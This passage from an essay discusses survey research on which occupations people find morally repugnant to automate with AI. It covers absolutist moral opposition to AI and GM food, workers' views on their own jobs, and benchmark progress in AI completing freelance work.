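In the survey reported in *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant rated ten randomly chosen occupations, for a total of 23,570 ratings. Participants read each occupation's official title and a standard description. They then said whether AI, with its current abilities, should help workers with the core tasks, and whether it should take those tasks over completely. Next they were asked to imagine an AI that could "outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost, and to say what they would support then.

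Someone who rejects today's AI as a tax adviser but accepts a better and cheaper one was objecting to its performance. People who reject both may be objecting on principle, because the second question is about an AI that does the job well.

Automation had majority support in 30% of the occupations with today's AI and in 58% with the imagined AI. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance comes from doubts about AI's performance. These are percentages of occupations, not of people or jobs, so cashiers count no more than nuclear reactor operators, although there are far more cashiers. Only about 25 people rated each occupation, which is enough to estimate the overall share but too few to say much about any single occupation, such as baker.

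People were much happier with AI as an aid. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard Business School article reprinted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, puts support at 94% with today's AI and nearly 96% with the imagined AI. But people may mean different things by "aid". In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of Americans said that AI should play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God, though they might still let a priest use it for the parish accounts.

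Friis and Riley's two questions don't perfectly separate objections to AI's performance from other objections. The imagined AI is cheaper as well as better, so some of the extra support may be due to the price. Everyone answered about today's AI first, so some may have thought the researchers expected a different answer about the better one. Both problems could make performance objections look more common than they are. Disbelief would have the opposite effect, because someone asked to imagine a flawless AI running a nuclear reactor may still picture an accident.

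A participant may also oppose automating bakeries because bakers need their wages. Better bread wouldn't remove this objection, so it counts as a principle objection. But it has little to do with whether baking should be a human role, and a generous pension for the bakers might remove it.

### The occupations people kept for humans

Friis and Riley also measured principle objections directly. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 7. One was that machines should never do the job, however much AI improves, and another was about feeling betrayed on discovering that AI was doing the work. Each occupation's moral repugnance score is the average of these ratings. The table shows five of the highest scores and five of the lowest.

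| High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|
| Clergy (5.91) | File clerks (2.17) |
| Childcare workers (5.86) | Search marketing strategists (2.31) |
| Marriage and family therapists (5.64) | Transportation planners (2.38) |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers (5.62) | Switchboard operators (2.52) |
| Athletes (5.52) | Biostatisticians (2.54) |

Friis and Riley classed AI in an occupation as morally repugnant if the 95% confidence interval for its average score lay entirely above 4, the midpoint of the scale. About 12% of occupations met this condition, including funeral directors and artists. The figure depends partly on how many people rated each occupation, because more ratings would have narrowed the intervals and moved some of the occupations they called ambivalent into the repugnant or permissible group.

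The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes AI as facing "complete rejection" in this group of occupations. That is too strong, since some people could still accept an AI priest when the average is 5.91 out of 7. About 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation even with the imagined AI, so at least three in ten were neither acceptable to a majority nor clearly repugnant. People were reluctant to automate the work of sports medicine physicians and bakers, for example, but their answers don't show whether they doubted the machine, worried about the workers or simply preferred a human.

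The occupations with the highest scores probably got them for different reasons. A machine that outran every sprinter wouldn't be a better athlete in any sense that spectators care about, because a race tests what people can do with their own bodies. The instruction to imagine an AI that outperforms humans therefore hardly makes sense for athletes. It may make no sense for clergy either, if the participant is a Catholic who believes that only a priest can give absolution. It does make sense for childcare, because anyone can recognise some of the results, such as a child who is safe, well fed and learning to talk. A father who accepts that a machine would achieve all this better, and still refuses it, must care about something else, perhaps that somebody is fond of his daughter.

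### Whether people mean "no matter what"

People can tell a researcher that a job should stay off-limits however good AI becomes without giving anything up. Psychologists have already argued about answers of this kind in research on genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin, in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64% of a representative American sample opposed genetic modification in food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that the law should prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. The researchers called this group absolute opponents.

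*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by a team that includes Inbar, reports four studies that extend this research to AI. The first examined American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found about as much moral language in those about AI as in those about genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and vaccines. Another version of the paper adds that moral language in headlines about AI surged after the launch of ChatGPT and of the image generator DALL-E. This is evidence of how journalists write about AI. A headline about a chatbot that harmed a teenager will contain moral words even if none of its readers objects to chatbots in principle.

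The next studies asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents said they would want it prohibited whatever its benefits, that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents of AI in art, companionship and legal work, three of the four uses it covered, disregarded risks and benefits.

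In theory, this is a stricter test of principle than Friis and Riley's, because it covers any benefit, not just a better and cheaper worker. But people may find its premise harder to take seriously. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, who later co-wrote the studies of people's aversion to moral decisions by machines, makes this criticism of the research on food. Their reanalysis of the data found that absolute opponents' moral judgements depended mostly on how much harm they saw in genetic modification. Perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. Someone who thinks modified maize poisons children may agree to prohibit it "no matter how great the benefits" while still picturing poisoned children. Similarly, someone may say AI companions would be wrong whatever their benefits because they can't imagine one that doesn't make lonely people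 lonelier. That would be a performance objection, though one that is very hard to shift.

Absolute opposition to genetically modified food is even more common among opponents in Europe. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin report that 93.1% of French opponents and 87.4% of German ones said they would prohibit it regardless of risks and benefits. Yet such people can change their minds. In a 2019 talk on the same research, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, the researchers reported that opposition responded specifically to arguments against people's moral objections. This seems reasonable, since safety data shouldn't much move a woman who thinks that altering genes is playing God, but she might reconsider if somebody asked how it differs from breeding cattle.

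The people who moralised AI usually defended their opposition in practical terms. The team found that people who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others, and in an early version of the paper they took this as support for the view that a general moral attitude comes first and the reasons afterwards. That may be true of some people, but the correlation doesn't establish it. Someone who thinks AI companies profit from other people's work without paying for it will object to both AI art and AI lawyers for that reason. People may also mention practical problems because they expect strangers to accept those more readily than moral convictions.

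A general attitude to AI also can't explain the pattern Friis and Riley found, in which people, on average, object so much more to an AI priest than to an AI file clerk. Such an attitude could explain why one person objects more than another to AI in every job.

Some evidence suggests that these attitudes last. The team invited one group of earlier participants back after 75 days and another after 573 days, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation in the original questionnaire used AI 42% less. This doesn't show that moral conviction caused the avoidance, since people who moralise AI may also trust it less. The result also concerns only people's own use of AI for grading, and someone who won't use it for that may still be willing to let others have an AI psychotherapist.

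### Other people's jobs and one's own

Friis and Riley didn't ask participants about their own occupations, so most had no job to protect when they answered. Their verdicts are therefore closer to considered judgements than those of the therapists and screenwriters who stood to lose work. But few participants can have known much about the jobs they were judging. Riley suspects that people will be less comfortable "when it actually starts happening".

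The occupations that people want to protect also tend to pay more, and they employ disproportionate numbers of women and White workers. A file clerk might reasonably ask why the public is upset about AI replacing family therapists but not about AI replacing her. Patients confide in their therapist, which may be a good reason, but it concerns what the patients would lose. The clerk needs her wages as much as the therapist does.

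*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports what American workers thought about automating tasks in their own jobs. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fear, concern or another negative feeling. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025, so a survey of what workers want is a poor guide to where AI will spread.

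Workers also distinguish between tasks within a job, which a score for the whole occupation conceals. At a seminar in New Zealand, Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they did and didn't give to AI, and why. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would use it to make infographics but not pictures of products for sale, because business depends on trust. Others talked about honesty and integrity, the kind of reason that a rating from 1 to 7 leaves out. These are thick concepts in Williams's sense, and the participants could use them to sort quite similar tasks without a theory of authenticity.

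### When the imagined AI begins to exist

Friis and Riley's participants had to imagine an AI that outperforms people, but for some work such an AI may soon exist. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 less than eight months later, although the newer models also had better supporting software. Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

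"Current capabilities" therefore covers much more now than when people answered the survey. Asking the same questions again could test Friis and Riley's conclusion. If people meant what they said about the imagined AI, support for automating the work that AI has since learned to do should have risen. If it hasn't, they may not have noticed the progress, or they may be more reluctant about a real machine than an imaginary one. Support for automating occupations that people now find repugnant to automate could also rise once they know somebody an AI psychotherapist has helped, or fall if they know somebody one has harmed.

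The index can't measure whether AI is getting better at being a priest or a childminder. Each freelance project produces a piece of work that a judge can compare with another. To score an AI childminder, the judges would first have to agree on what makes an afternoon with a toddler go well, and they might disagree about whether affection is part of the job or only a way to keep the child calm.

### The public's list and Woodward's

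Friis and Riley's participants judged thousands of cases without being asked for a moral theory or stating one, as the judgement-first view would lead us to expect. Their agreement doesn't make them right about AI clergy, just as most Americans' disapproval of interracial marriage in 1958 didn't make it wrong. They may still have had a view of what a good life contains, even though they didn't state a theory.

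The occupations respondents protected resemble Woodward's list of activities that people shouldn't automate. Artists, childcare workers, therapists and judges all do work on that list, and the clergy serve the knowledge of God, which Woodward counts among the basic goods. The survey is consistent with two explanations of this resemblance. A defender of the good-first view can say that ordinary people already have a rough idea of the human goods, which natural law only makes explicit, while a defender of the judgement-first view can say that Woodward's list is plausible because it fits judgements people had already made.

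Researchers could learn more by comparing people who disagree about the good in question. If believers found AI clergy repugnant and atheists didn't mind, the objection would probably depend on the value people place on worship. If atheists objected just as strongly, their reason could hardly be to protect the knowledge of God. They might think that a dying man who asks for a priest is owed someone who believes the words being said, and they could think this without believing that prayer does him any good.
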